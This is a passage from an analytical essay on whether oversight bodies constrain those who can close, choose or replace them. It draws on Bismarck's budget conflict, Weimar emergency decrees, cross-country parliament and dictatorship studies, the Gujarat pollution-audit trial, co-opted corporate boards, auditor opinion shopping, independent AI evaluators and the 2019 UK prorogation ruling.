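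Another article of the Prussian constitution made Bismarck's position much easier by letting the government go on collecting existing taxes until a new law changed them. The Prussian parliament therefore could not stop these taxes without the king's agreement, whereas the English Parliament could let William III's customs duties expire by not renewing them. Officials went on collecting, most people went on paying, and revenue rose each year as the economy grew.

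The king dissolved the house again in September 1863, and the voters again gave the opposition a majority. In January 1864 the house refused Bismarck a loan of 12 million thalers for a war against Denmark. He fought the war anyway, paying for it from reserves and current revenue. The following year he raised about 13 million thalers by selling the state's rights in a railway company.

The house met, debated and voted against the government, and the government spent the money anyway. Protecting the house from dissolution would have changed little, because Bismarck was bypassing it while it sat. Bagehot wanted voters to settle such disputes, but here they had sided with parliament twice and the government had carried on.

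Military victory ended the conflict. Prussia defeated Austria at Königgrätz on 3 July 1866, the day of another election. Most people voted before they heard the news, but the Conservatives still rose from fewer than 40 seats to more than 130. Bismarck then asked parliament to approve the unauthorised spending retroactively, which lawyers call an indemnity. On 3 September the lower house agreed by 230 votes to 75, and the same law let the government spend up to 154 million thalers in 1866.

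Bismarck had just won a war and could have gone on without the indemnity. By asking for it, he conceded that lawful spending required parliament's consent, and some liberals thought this was worth having. But the king kept his army reform and told members who came to thank him that he would do the same again in the same circumstances. This hardly counts as restraint. At most, parliament kept a legal claim that it might use against a weaker government.

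### The Reichstag in July 1930

Heinrich Brüning became German chancellor in March 1930 without a majority in the Reichstag, the elected national parliament. He needed its votes for taxes and spending cuts to close a deficit during the slump. On 16 July the Reichstag rejected a central part of his programme by 256 votes to 193. President Hindenburg put the programme into force the same day under Article 48 of the constitution, which allowed him to take emergency measures when public order was in serious danger.

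Article 48 also obliged the president to withdraw a measure if the Reichstag demanded it. On 18 July the Reichstag voted 236 to 221 to demand withdrawal, and Brüning at once announced that Hindenburg had dissolved it. On 26 July the president reissued the measures in an expanded decree.

The Weimar constitution allowed sixty days for a new election and another thirty before the new members had to meet. Until then, nobody could demand that the new decree be withdrawn. The president could dissolve the Reichstag only once for the same reason, but since he stated the reason himself, he could usually find another.

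On its face, this was an appeal to the voters of the kind Bagehot described. The new Reichstag, elected on 14 September, met in October with all its old powers. But the Nazis had risen from 12 seats to 107 and the Communists from 54 to 77. The Social Democrats, who had led the attack on the July decree, now feared that bringing Brüning down would cause another election and strengthen the Nazis further, so that month they helped to block attempts to revoke his decrees. This was anticipatory restraint, though the members feared what the voters would do next more than the loss of their own seats.

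After that, the government relied more and more on decrees. Between 1930 and 1932, the Reichstag's sittings fell from 94 a year to 13 and the laws it passed from 98 to 5, while emergency decrees rose from 5 to at least 60. Hindenburg dropped Brüning in May 1932 and appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor in January 1933. That March, an intimidated Reichstag passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws without it.

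The dissolution of 1930 established that if the Reichstag used its one check on emergency decrees, the president could dissolve it and keep the decree. This was only one cause of what followed. The slump would have strengthened the extreme parties anyway, and no moderate majority could have governed instead.

### What famous cases leave out

These episodes are a poor guide to how often a government gets away with closing an assembly, because historians remember them for ending in war, revolution or dictatorship, or for a famous statesman's victory. Many assemblies disappeared quietly. No French king called the Estates-General between 1615 and 1789, and the Cortes of Castile, a parliament that had once bargained over taxes, stopped meeting in the 1660s. Cox notes that absolute rulers on the continent had gained direct control of taxation, so they no longer had to bargain for it. Including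 more of these quiet closures would make closing an assembly look safer for the ruler than the fate of Charles I suggests.

The selection also leaves out rulers who considered closing their parliaments but decided against it. Such decisions rarely leave a record, and we know that William III talked of proroguing Parliament in 1689 because a listener wrote it down. If many rulers did the same, the famous clashes understate how much a parliament can restrain a ruler who has the power to dissolve it.

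There are also too few cases to separate the effect of money from that of luck. Charles I might have lasted much longer without a parliament if he had left the Scottish church alone. Bismarck might have fallen if Austria had won at Königgrätz, and the Prussian parliament would then be a standard example of a successful check. Despite these doubts, the cases show a modest pattern. Governments had little reason to give way to a body they had closed or ignored as long as they could keep collecting enough money, but they did have reason to when they suddenly needed more.

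| Government | What it needed from the body | How it did without | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles I, England | Taxes for war | Peace, unvoted customs, fines, nearly £200,000 a year in ship money | 11 years, 1629–1640 | War with Scotland and the collapse of ship money |
| Charles II, England | Little while at peace | Customs for life and under £400,000 from France | Almost 4 years, 1681–1685 | His death |
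| William III, England | Taxes that kept expiring, an army, loans | He could not for long; he dissolved Parliament in 1690 but called another | Weeks | A new Commons that also kept the customs grants short |
| Louis XV, France | Registration of taxes and working courts | New courts with salaried judges | Almost 4 years, 1771–1774 | His death and a new king's wish to be popular |
| William I and Bismarck, Prussia | A yearly budget and money for the army | Existing taxes, reserves, about 13 million thalers from railway rights | 4 years, 1862–1866 | Victory over Austria and an indemnity |
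| Hindenburg and Brüning, Germany | Votes for taxes and cuts | Emergency decrees, one of them reissued after revocation | Nearly 3 months until the new Reichstag met, 1930; decrees continued afterwards | The new Reichstag tolerated the decrees; dictatorship followed in 1933 |

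## Cross-country studies of parliaments that rulers could close

Scholars can reduce the bias towards famous cases by recording every assembly they can find over several centuries, or every dictatorship over several decades. Another difficulty remains because rulers did not create or call assemblies at random.

### Counting the years in which parliaments met

In *The rise and decline of European parliaments, 1188–1789* (2012), the economic historians Jan Luiten van Zanden, Eltjo Buringh and Maarten Bosker collected the meeting records of 32 parliaments. They counted only assemblies in which towns had representatives alongside the church and the nobility. Their index is the number of years per century in which a parliament met. The average rose from 0.3 in the twelfth century to 36 in the sixteenth, then fell to 24 in the eighteenth. After 1500, parliaments met more often in England, Sweden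 and the Netherlands, and less often in Spain, France and most of central Europe.

The first parliament by this definition met in 1188 in León, Spain, where Alfonso IX had just become king. In one early bargain, the towns paid him not to change the value of the coinage for seven years. After that, he had to meet them again to get another payment. Short tax grants later kept William III returning to Parliament in much the same way.

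Between 1307 and 1508, the English Parliament met less often as a king's reign went on. It always met in his first year. The chance that a year passed without a parliament was 14 per cent in the fourth to seventh years and about half by the fifteenth to twenty-second. A king who was safely on the throne needed less support. Parliament had also often granted him a tax for the rest of his reign, which only his successor would have to negotiate again.

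Van Zanden and colleagues see a similar pattern between countries. Silver from the Americas gave Spanish kings an income that no parliament controlled, and the Danish king earned growing revenue from tolls on ships entering the Baltic. Parliaments declined in both countries, and the Danish king abolished Denmark's in 1660.

The index measures how often a parliament met, not how much influence it had. The Prussian lower house met every year while Bismarck spent money against its votes, so it would have scored as highly as if he had obeyed it. In a 2010 version of the study, van Zanden and colleagues wrote that the index was good at identifying extremes but "perhaps more problematic" for intermediate cases, such as a parliament that met every third year. In the published version, they wrote that it captured intermediate cases "rather well", though they still called it a rough proxy.

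### Parliaments and the growth of cities

Van Zanden and colleagues also tested whether active parliaments helped the economy. They used 1,864 population figures for European cities with at least 10,000 people, taken at hundred-year intervals from 800 to 1800. They compared each city with itself over time, after removing the Europe-wide trend, to see whether it was larger after a century in which its parliament met often. They also controlled for other changes, such as a city gaining a university or becoming self-governing.

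For each extra year per century in which a parliament met, city populations were about 0.2 per cent larger. At that rate, cities under a parliament that met every year would be about a fifth larger than cities under one that never met. Having a parliament in name made no clear difference to city size.

They concluded that a parliament had to meet in at least 16 years of a century to have an effect, or 35 by a stricter statistical test. This reads too much into the estimates. In their model the effect rises by the same amount with each additional meeting, with no threshold at 16 or 35. Those are the points where the estimate becomes precise enough to rule out zero, which depends partly on how much data they had.

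The result also depends heavily on Britain and the Low Countries, which had both active parliaments and fast-growing cities. Without them, the estimated effect of more frequent meetings is smaller and could easily be due to chance. The combined effect of having a parliament and of its meetings still passes the weaker of the two tests.

City growth is at best indirect evidence that a parliament restrained a king. Merchants might have prospered because parliament gave them somewhere to settle disputes with one another, even if the king did as he liked. The estimates also do not establish that parliaments caused the growth. Van Zanden and colleagues say this would require an instrument, meaning something that made some parliaments meet more often but did not otherwise affect cities. They did not find one, and they describe their results as a first step.

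### Distance as a cause that rulers did not choose

The political scientist David Stasavage studied how geographic distance, which was largely outside a ruler's control, affected assemblies. In *When Distance Mattered* (2010), he argued that assemblies were harder to sustain in large states because travel was slow and expensive. Members who wanted to check how a king spent their money had to meet regularly, and in a large kingdom the effort of travelling could outweigh the benefit.

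Møller (2017), in *State Formation, Regime Change, and Economic Development*, describes Stasavage's study of 24 European states between 1250 and 1800. Stasavage recorded whether each state had an assembly, whether the assembly could veto taxes, whether it audited spending, and how often it met. He compared these with measures of distance, such as the straight-line distance the average member would have to travel. Assemblies in the smallest quarter of states met on average more than once every two years, while those in the largest quarter met less than once every three years. Smaller states were also more likely to have an assembly, and to have one that audited spending.

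Stasavage checked the result within France, where several regions had their own assemblies. His estimates from the wider sample predicted reasonably well how often the assemblies met in 11 of 13 regions. In Normandy and Brittany, the assemblies met more often than would be expected for regions of that size.

Stasavage expected distance to be unrelated to whether an assembly could veto taxes, because a veto does not require frequent meetings, and he found no relationship. But there was little variation to explain, since only Denmark and Naples had an assembly without a veto. Most assemblies therefore had the right to refuse taxes, but they could use it only when they met. The French Estates-General, for example, had this right throughout the long period when no king called it.

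Coding decisions can affect the results in a sample of only 24 states. Stasavage coded Russia as never having an assembly, whereas van Zanden and colleagues thought it had a parliament from 1598 to 1653.

Distance is probably not the instrument that van Zanden and colleagues needed. It affected how often parliaments met, and kings could not easily change it, but cities in compact states could also trade with one another more cheaply, and so might have grown faster without any parliament. Stasavage's results explain why some assemblies were easier to keep going, but they do not show how much those assemblies restrained anyone.

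### Legislatures under modern dictators

Studies of modern dictatorships have better economic data. In *Political Institutions under Dictatorship* (2008), Jennifer Gandhi compared dictatorships around the world from 1946 to 2002 and found that those with legislatures had faster economic growth. Her measure was based on whether a country had a legislature and whether more than one party sat in it, so a multiparty legislature that amended the dictator's bills scored the same as one that passed them all unchanged.

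In *Do authoritarian institutions constrain?* (2008), Joseph Wright used data on 121 authoritarian regimes between 1950 and 2002 to try to separate binding legislatures, which could restrain a dictator, from nonbinding ones, which could not. He argued that a dictator who depended on domestic investors would create a binding legislature to reassure them that he would not take their property. A dictator who relied on oil or minerals would create a nonbinding legislature to bribe and divide his opponents. Wright found that binding legislatures were associated with higher growth and investment, and nonbinding ones with lower growth.

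If, as Wright argues, dictators create binding legislatures when they depend on investors, they already have a reason to treat investors well. The higher investment could come from that reason, from the legislature, or from both.

Researchers cannot tell from growth figures what a legislature prevented, so in *Unbundling the Relationship between Authoritarian Legislatures and Political Risk*, Jensen, Malesky and Weymouth (2014) looked separately at two risks to investors. One is expropriation, in which the government takes their property. The other is that a company's managers or controlling owners cheat its smaller shareholders. If legislatures restrain dictators, the risk of expropriation should be lower where legislatures are stronger.

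There was no such relationship in the ratings of political risk insurers, who price the risk of expropriation. *What good is a fake legislature* describes survey evidence that few investors thought these legislatures made their projects safer, and more thought they increased the risk of policy changes. But countries with stronger authoritarian legislatures did have better legal protection for small shareholders.

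This result is plausible for a body that a dictator can close. He loses little by letting members write rules that stop one businessman from cheating another, and he may gain from the extra investment. But members who tried to stop him from taking an oilfield would threaten something he wanted.

The small number of cases makes the finding of no relationship less secure. In *Supplementary material for Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk* (2015), Matthew Wilson and Joseph Wright list the data they used to replicate it, which covered 51 cases, about 40 with a legislature and 11 without. The risk ratings varied so widely that a simple comparison of groups this small could miss a difference of almost a full point on the seven-point scale.

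The result may also combine two opposite relationships. In *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk*, Wilson and Wright (2015) used records of governments nationalising oil companies. Countries with legislatures had a higher risk of nationalisation in personalist dictatorships, where power rests with one man more than with a party or an army, and a lower risk in other dictatorships. More than half of the 51 cases in the replication were personalist, so the two relationships could have cancelled out. But oil is one unusual industry, and these are correlations too. A personalist ruler in trouble may, for instance, both call a legislature and seize oil because he needs supporters.

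Restraint on rulers also may not always appear in growth figures. Hanson studied up to 84 countries between 1960 and 2005 and found that in poor countries, checks on rulers affected neither productivity growth nor the growth of capital per worker. The government's basic authority over its territory had a strong positive effect on both.

### Pepinsky's objection

In *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (2014), Thomas Pepinsky argued that much of this research had not shown that institutions affected anything. Dictators create legislatures to suit their purposes and can change them when those purposes change. If a dictator sets one up because he already has to bargain with powerful people, that need could explain both the legislature and his good behaviour.

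An invented example shows how large the resulting mistake can be. Suppose half of 100 rulers need loans from local merchants and the other half rely on oil revenue. Over ten years, 10 per cent of the rulers who need loans seize somebody's property, and 50 per cent of those with oil do. Assemblies have no effect, but rulers who need loans are more likely to create them.

| Rulers | With an assembly | Seizures | Without an assembly | Seizures |
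|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need loans | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Live on oil | 10 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 50 | 9 (18%) | 50 | 21 (42%) |

Among rulers with the same source of income, the rate of seizures is the same with and without an assembly. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that assemblies cut seizures by more than half. Researchers can account for oil revenue because they can measure it, but a ruler's private fear of his generals is much harder to account for.

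Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose that powerful families insist on an assembly only when they distrust the ruler, and that distrusted rulers would seize property 60 per cent of the time without an assembly but only 30 per cent of the time with one. Rulers whom the families trust have no assembly and also seize property 30 per cent of the time. The two groups have the same seizure rate, even though assemblies halved it among distrusted rulers. A flat line like the one Jensen and colleagues found could therefore conceal some restraint.

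The power to dissolve adds another distortion. If a ruler closes his legislature in March because it opposes a seizure of property, then takes the property in June, a researcher who records whether the country had a legislature at the end of each year will count the seizure among countries without one. The legislature's failure to prevent the seizure then makes legislatures look more effective. Recording whether a legislature existed at the start of the year would avoid this error, unless the ruler waited until the following year to take the property.

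Pepinsky's objection means that we cannot attribute the whole difference between countries with and without legislatures to the legislatures themselves, but they may still have some effect. A ruler may create a legislature because he needs to bargain, and then find that it makes bargains easier to keep, as Boix and Svolik's model predicts.

### Comparing rulers who started out weak

Comparing rulers who had similar reasons to share power can reduce the problem. Anne Meng did this in *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020), which covers 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010. She had doubts about legislatures and instead recorded term limits, constitutional rules on who succeeds the leader, and appointments to important cabinet posts. A vice president with a recognised claim to succeed the leader, for example, gives discontented allies someone to rally behind.

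Leaders who were weak when they took office were more likely to accept such limits, as Pepinsky's objection implies. But among weak leaders, Meng found that those who shared power faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer than those who did not. If weakness alone explained both the power-sharing and the leaders' survival, this difference should not have appeared.

Her comparison is still observational. Two leaders she classified as weak might have differed in skill or in the loyalty of their armies, and the more capable one might have been better at both sharing power and surviving. Longer survival also benefits the ruler. It shows that his allies trusted the arrangement enough not to overthrow him, but not that it changed how he governed everyone else.

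### Early elections in parliamentary democracies

In *The Electoral Benefits of Opportunistic Election Timing* (2016), Petra Schleiter and Margit Tavits studied 318 elections in 27 European parliamentary democracies from 1945 to 2013. They estimated that calling an early election at a favourable time gained governments about five percentage points of the vote.

Governments call early elections when they expect to do well, so they would have won some of their extra votes on any nearby date. Even careful statistical adjustment may not remove all of this bias. Still, waiting for good economic news plausibly wins a government some votes.

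Goplerud and Schleiter's dissolution index is less exposed to this problem, because a government's popularity does not affect its score. But the scores depend on judgement. For example, nobody measured how much a rule requiring the cabinet to decide jointly weakens the power to dissolve, and a different figure would change some countries' positions. The index also measures only how freely a government can act against parliament, and parliament's power to act against the government may vary just as much.

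If the five-point estimate is even roughly right, a popular government may gain by dissolving parliament. An oversight body is usually protected because closing it would hurt the overseen party, but here that protection is missing when the government is strongest. The new parliament may still restrain the government once its popularity fades.

### What the numbers support

The best-supported finding is that rulers call assemblies more often when they need something from them. The English records are especially persuasive because they cover the same kings as the kings' need declined, so differences between countries cannot explain the pattern. The evidence that assemblies change what rulers do is much weaker. It is weakest for expropriation, where a ruler has most to gain by ignoring the assembly, and somewhat better for rules about how private parties treat one another.

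These correlations are more useful for predicting how rulers behave than for designing institutions. One might reasonably expect a dictator who calls his legislature every year to seize less property than a dictator who never calls one, because he probably depends on its members. But persuading the second dictator to open a legislature would not necessarily make him behave like the first. He would still have his oil revenue, and he could close the legislature the first time it objected.

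## Experiments and company data on overseers chosen by those they oversee

Economists in India were able to assign pollution auditors at random, an experiment that nobody can run with legislatures to see how dictators respond. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat had required certain industrial plants to submit reports from private auditors on their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose a client. In 2009 the state's pollution regulator, which doubted the reports, asked researchers to help reform the system.

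### The Gujarat audit trial

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery left about half of the plants under the old system and moved the rest to a new one, which differed in four ways:

1. Chance, and not the plant, decided which auditor a plant got.
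2. A common pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was higher than most plants had been paying.
3. Technical staff went back to some of the plants and repeated the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The repeated readings showed that the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors often wrote down a number just below the limit. They may have invented readings out of laziness, but the frequency of readings just below the limit suggests that they knew what their clients wanted.

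From the auditors' reports alone, no one could have known whether the industry was clean or the auditors were afraid to report pollution. The researchers measured the pollution themselves and found that the auditors' silence was mostly anticipatory restraint, or something close to it.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Emissions also fell by 28 per cent, mainly because of cuts at the plants that had polluted most, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the trial. Duflo and colleagues express the same fall as 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

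The auditors could not punish anyone, but they reported to a regulator that could order a plant to close, and the worst polluters had the most to fear from an accurate report. The trial is therefore evidence about the effect of exposing polluters to someone with the power to act.

A lottery decided which plants changed systems, so the trial is strong evidence that the four changes together made auditors more truthful and plants cleaner. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from bringing in more honest people.

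However, the trial cannot show how much each change contributed. Auditors chosen by the plants might have been honest if they had expected someone to repeat their readings. Random assignment alone might have achieved little, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of checks could invent readings without visiting the plant. Separating these possibilities would have required a different group of plants for each change. The bonus began a year after the other changes, which gives a hint about its effect, but by then auditors and plants had also had a year to learn how the new system worked.

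In the Gujarat experiment, overseers chosen and paid by the plants failed badly, and a package that took both powers away from the plants and added checks did much better. The experiment therefore does not prove that taking away the power to choose an overseer is enough.

Gujarat extended random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to plants, and neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials have any say in the match.

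### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, but the chief executive usually has some influence over who joins the board. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, used this to build a simple measure from the records of about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies between 1996 and 2010:

Co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

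On average, 47 per cent of a board's directors had joined under the person they were supposed to supervise. Yet 69 per cent of directors counted as independent in the usual sense, meaning they neither worked for the company nor had other close ties to it.

Coles and colleagues tested whether co-opted boards were slower to react to failure. Boards are generally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the company's shares do badly. This link weakened by almost two-thirds when co-option rose by one standard deviation (about three more co-opted directors on a board of ten), and it almost disappeared on a wholly co-opted board. Chief executives' pay was also about 7 per cent higher for the same rise in co-option, but it did not depend more on results.

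Co-opted directors, meaning those who joined the board after the chief executive took office, were no better at monitoring when they counted as independent. The monitoring seemed to come from independent directors who were already on the board when he arrived, many of whom had hired him. Over a chief executive's time in office, the independent share of the board stayed near 69 per cent, but directors who had joined under him gradually replaced those from before his time. A yearly count of independent directors would therefore not have shown that he was slowly remaking the board.

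These are correlations, and the main concern is that something else causes both the friendly board and the lenient treatment. A chief executive with an outstanding reputation might get his preferred directors, a large salary and patience after a bad year, even if the directors judged him entirely on merit. Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, and they allowed for how long the chief executive had served. Neither step accounts for a reputation that grows during his time in office.

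They therefore looked for a rise in co-option that chief executives had not arranged. In 2002 the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly added new independent directors. Because these directors joined under the sitting chief executive, the rule made boards more co-opted, although it was meant to strengthen them.

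| What Coles and colleagues measured as co-option rose | Main comparison | Test using the 2002 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Link between poor share returns and dismissal | Weaker | Weaker, but only just distinguishable from chance |
| Chief executive's pay | Higher | Higher |
| Link between pay and share price | No clear change | No clear change |
| Investment in buildings and equipment | Higher | No clear change |

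The second test's results point in the same direction as the main ones, but they are less reassuring than that suggests. Its estimate for pay is nearly four times the main one, and would mean that going from no co-opted directors to a full board of them more than doubled a chief executive's pay, which is hard to believe. The companies that did not yet comply in 2001 were already unusual, and the 2002 reforms changed much else about how boards worked. Coles and colleagues tried to subtract the effect of those other changes, but had to estimate it from companies that already complied.

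The measure of dismissal is also rough. Companies rarely admit to firing anyone, so the study counted every chief executive who left before age 60 as forced out, including any who left for a better job. In the same estimates, departures at companies with average returns were more common when the board was more co-opted. The finding that departures depended less on performance under more co-opted boards therefore does not imply that those boards kept their chief executives longer.

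Some researchers accept that co-opted boards are more lenient but think this can be good for the company. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* finds more innovation at companies with such boards and suggests that managers take more risks when one failure will not end their careers. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, reports mixed findings. The dispute is over whether chief executives ought to be tightly constrained, and both sides largely agree that an overseer constrains the overseen party less when that party chose it.

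A co-opted board may also help the chief executive avoid checks from outside the board. Miah (2025) links co-opted boards to more anti-takeover provisions, which make it harder for an outsider to buy a badly run company and replace its managers.

### Companies that change auditors to get a better opinion

Companies also need an outside auditor to check their accounts. The auditor gives an unfavourable opinion if the accounts contain a serious problem or the company may fail. Such an opinion can lower the share price and make borrowing harder, so managers have a reason to replace an auditor who is about to give one. Replacing an auditor for this reason is called opinion shopping.

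Early American studies concluded that opinion shopping did not work, because companies that changed auditors did not generally get better opinions afterwards than before. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that the new opinions should instead be compared with those the companies would have received had they kept their old auditors. Suppose, for example, that 100 struggling companies change auditors. Their old auditors criticised 50 of them the year before and, because the companies were getting worse, would have criticised 80 this year. The new auditors criticise 60. Unfavourable opinions have risen from 50 to 60, but there are 20 fewer than there would have been without the change.

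The difficulty is that nobody observes the 80. Lennox estimated it in three steps:

1. He used companies that kept their auditors, as well as companies that changed them, to model how likely an unfavourable opinion was in each situation.
2. For every company, he predicted the chance of an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and the chance if it changed.
3. He tested whether companies tended to make the choice with the lower predicted chance.

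British companies did engage in opinion shopping. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, then applied the same method to the United States for 1996 to 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 per cent of auditor dismissals. The rest had other motives, so a dismissal is only weak evidence that a company wanted to avoid an unfavourable audit opinion.

American companies had to promptly disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the outgoing one, while British companies did not even have to notify the London Stock Exchange of the change. Share prices tended to fall when an American company disclosed a disagreement, which made dismissing an auditor more expensive, but some companies evidently still found it worthwhile.

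The weak point of Lennox's method is that it has to predict an opinion the company never received, and the prediction may be misleading if managers know something the model leaves out. For example, a company about to recover might move to a cheaper auditor and get a clean opinion because it has recovered, but the model could misclassify that opinion as lenient. Another of Lennox's results makes this explanation less likely for the group as a whole. Dismissals that the model classified as opinion shopping came significantly later in the reporting period than other dismissals, when managers would have had a better idea of what the auditor was going to write.

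Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, used the same method on Spanish companies and again found that companies could shop for favourable opinions by changing audit firms. Changing partners within the same firm did not work, although earlier research in China had found that it did. The agreement between the British, American and Spanish results is encouraging, but the method's weakness affects all of them.

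A similar pattern appears among consultants who advise companies on executive pay. *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* examined large British companies between 2002 and 2008. Executives at companies that switched their main consultant got bigger salary rises that year and less risky pay packages, while companies that only added consultants gave no such increases. The new consultant may not have caused the rise, because a board that had already decided to pay more might have hired one to arrange it.

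In many companies, a committee of directors is supposed to protect the auditor from managers. Lennox found that these audit committees were less likely to approve dismissals that looked like opinion shopping. He had to infer disapproval, because companies disclosed only whether a committee had approved a dismissal, and some committees that hadn't approved had taken no part in the decision. After a committee disapproved, its independent members were more likely to leave. They may have resigned in protest, or managers may have pushed them out. Either way, the next auditor had fewer defenders. Requiring a second overseer's consent to dismiss the first therefore protects the first only to the extent that the second is secure in its own position.

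### Evaluators of AI systems

Outside evaluators now test AI systems for dangerous abilities and other faults, often at the developer's invitation. No field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared evaluators chosen or paid by a developer with those chosen or paid by someone else. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists the effect of conflicts of interest on AI evaluators' judgments as a topic that still needs research, and meanwhile draws on older work about auditors.

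A developer's power over an evaluator often comes from controlling access. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe too hard risk losing access. An evaluator who hopes to examine the next model is in much the same position as a Gujarat auditor who hoped to keep a client, even if the developer doesn't pay the evaluator.

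Ties between evaluators and manufacturers are common in medicine. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* reviewed 131 studies of commercial systems that analyse images of the eye and found that only 38 per cent were independent of the manufacturer. This figure does not show whether the ties changed the results.

Two other studies come closer to the question without answering it. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, reports that medical AI's apparent safety changed with the judge, including when the judge was a model from the same provider. That is a reason to care who does the judging, but a model has no contract to lose, so the study doesn't test the effect of possible dismissal. The study was also small, its sole author was one of three human raters, and his own company funded it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated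 a market in which a developer could gain privileged access to a public leaderboard. One simulated developer gained about eight percentage points of market share on average while putting slightly less into safety. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, including a setting that made the effect as large as possible.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends independent auditors for the leading developers, with public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. It also suggests that publishing an audit's terms may improve its quality when the client pays. Gujarat gives reason to doubt that openness about payment would be enough, because everyone there, including the regulator that received the reports, knew that the plants paid their auditors.

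### From replacing an overseer to closing a body

The plants and companies in these studies could choose, pay and replace individual overseers, but they could not abolish auditing or do without a board. Closing a whole oversight body is a related but different power.

Choosing an overseer can be more useful to the overseen party than getting rid of one. A plant that changes its auditor still gets a report with an auditor's endorsement, which it would lose if it abolished the audit. Similarly, Charles II's new borough charters gave his brother a parliament that was both lawful and friendly. Gujarat's law guaranteed that audits would continue, but the audit reports were false for years.

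In other ways the studies probably make dissolvable bodies look weaker than they are. An auditor who refuses to cooperate is easy to replace because competitors will take the work, whereas Charles I had no other legislature to turn to when the House of Commons refused him taxes. An auditor also usually faces the client alone and in private, while members of an assembly can support one another and object in public. The studies apply better to small advisory councils, which a company can easily replace, and to watchdogs whom a ruler can remove one at a time, such as the inspectors general who investigate American federal agencies.

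The Gujarat remedy also requires something that a second team can measure again to check the first result. Two competent teams with the same instruments should get similar readings from a chimney, but they may honestly disagree about whether an AI model is safe to release or whether a war justifies a tax. A bonus for accuracy doesn't help when nobody can establish which answer was accurate.

The plants in Gujarat could not cancel the lottery that assigned their auditors, because the regulator ran it. A company that voluntarily lets someone else assign its evaluators, including any who work inside its offices, could go back to choosing them after the first damaging report. Evaluators who expected this might soften that report, as auditors in Gujarat did before the lottery, even though the company had neither picked nor paid them.

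## What courts and removal rules add

A company or government can break a promise to leave its overseers alone unless a third party can enforce the promise. That third party is usually a court, though it may be a public official, such as the state attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. A court can take away the overseen party's power to dissolve its overseer only if the court has authority to rule on the closure and does so while the overseer can still do the interrupted work.

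### The prorogation of 2019

On 28 August 2019 Queen Elizabeth II, on the advice of Prime Minister Boris Johnson, ordered the prorogation of the British Parliament from the second week of September until 14 October. Britain was due to leave the European Union on 31 October, and most members of the Commons opposed leaving without an agreement. Governments usually prorogue Parliament for about a week before a new session, but this prorogation would have taken up five of the eight weeks between the end of the summer recess and the exit date.

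Gina Miller, a businesswoman, challenged Johnson's advice in London, and a group of parliamentarians did so in Edinburgh. The High Court in London held that the matter was political and not for judges, while Scottish appeal judges found the prorogation unlawful. The UK Supreme Court heard both cases together, and on 24 September its eleven justices ruled unanimously against Johnson in *R (Miller) v The Prime Minister* (2019).

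Under the court's test, a prorogation is unlawful if it frustrates or prevents Parliament's work as a legislature and as supervisor of the government, without reasonable justification. The effect must also be serious enough for judges to step in. Locke thought only the people could judge a ruler who hindered the legislature, but here judges did so on the evidence, without having to decide Johnson's motive. His government produced papers about preparing a new legislative programme, but no minister or official gave a sworn explanation of why that took five weeks.

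The remedy was unusually strong. The justices held that because the advice was unlawful, the Queen's order had no more legal effect than a blank sheet of paper, and Parliament had not been prorogued. The Speakers of the two Houses could therefore resume sittings without asking Johnson, and the Commons sat the next day. If the court had only declared his advice unlawful, Johnson would still have controlled when Parliament came back. He said he disagreed with the ruling, but he obeyed it. In October his government prorogued Parliament again, for six days.

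Critics thought the High Court had been right. It had found no legal standard for deciding when a prorogation was too long, and governments had used prorogation for political advantage before. In 1948 Clement Attlee's government arranged a short extra session to speed up a law that reduced the power of the Lords. The legal philosopher John Finnis argued that the government's accountability to Parliament was a political convention, and that the Supreme Court had wrongly turned it into a legal rule. Parliament had its own remedies, since the Commons sat for several days in early September and could have voted the government out.

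The Supreme Court dealt with the general objection by answering that a decision can be political and still exceed a legal power, and that judges must decide where a power ends. Finnis's point about Parliament's own remedies is weaker than it looks, because a vote of no confidence might have led to an election, leaving Parliament dissolved as the exit date approached. But the critics are right that the "reasonable justification" test leaves a good deal to judges. It was fairly easy to apply to a five-week prorogation with no sworn explanation, but would be much harder to apply if the prorogation lasted three weeks and the government gave a plausible sworn explanation.

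The ruling changed Brexit less than its fame suggests. Parliament's main constraint on Johnson that autumn was an act requiring him to ask for more time if he had no agreement, which became law on 9 September, just before the prorogation began. The ruling gave members back about two weeks to question ministers. Johnson won a large majority in the December election, and the new Commons approved his agreement.

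### The Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022

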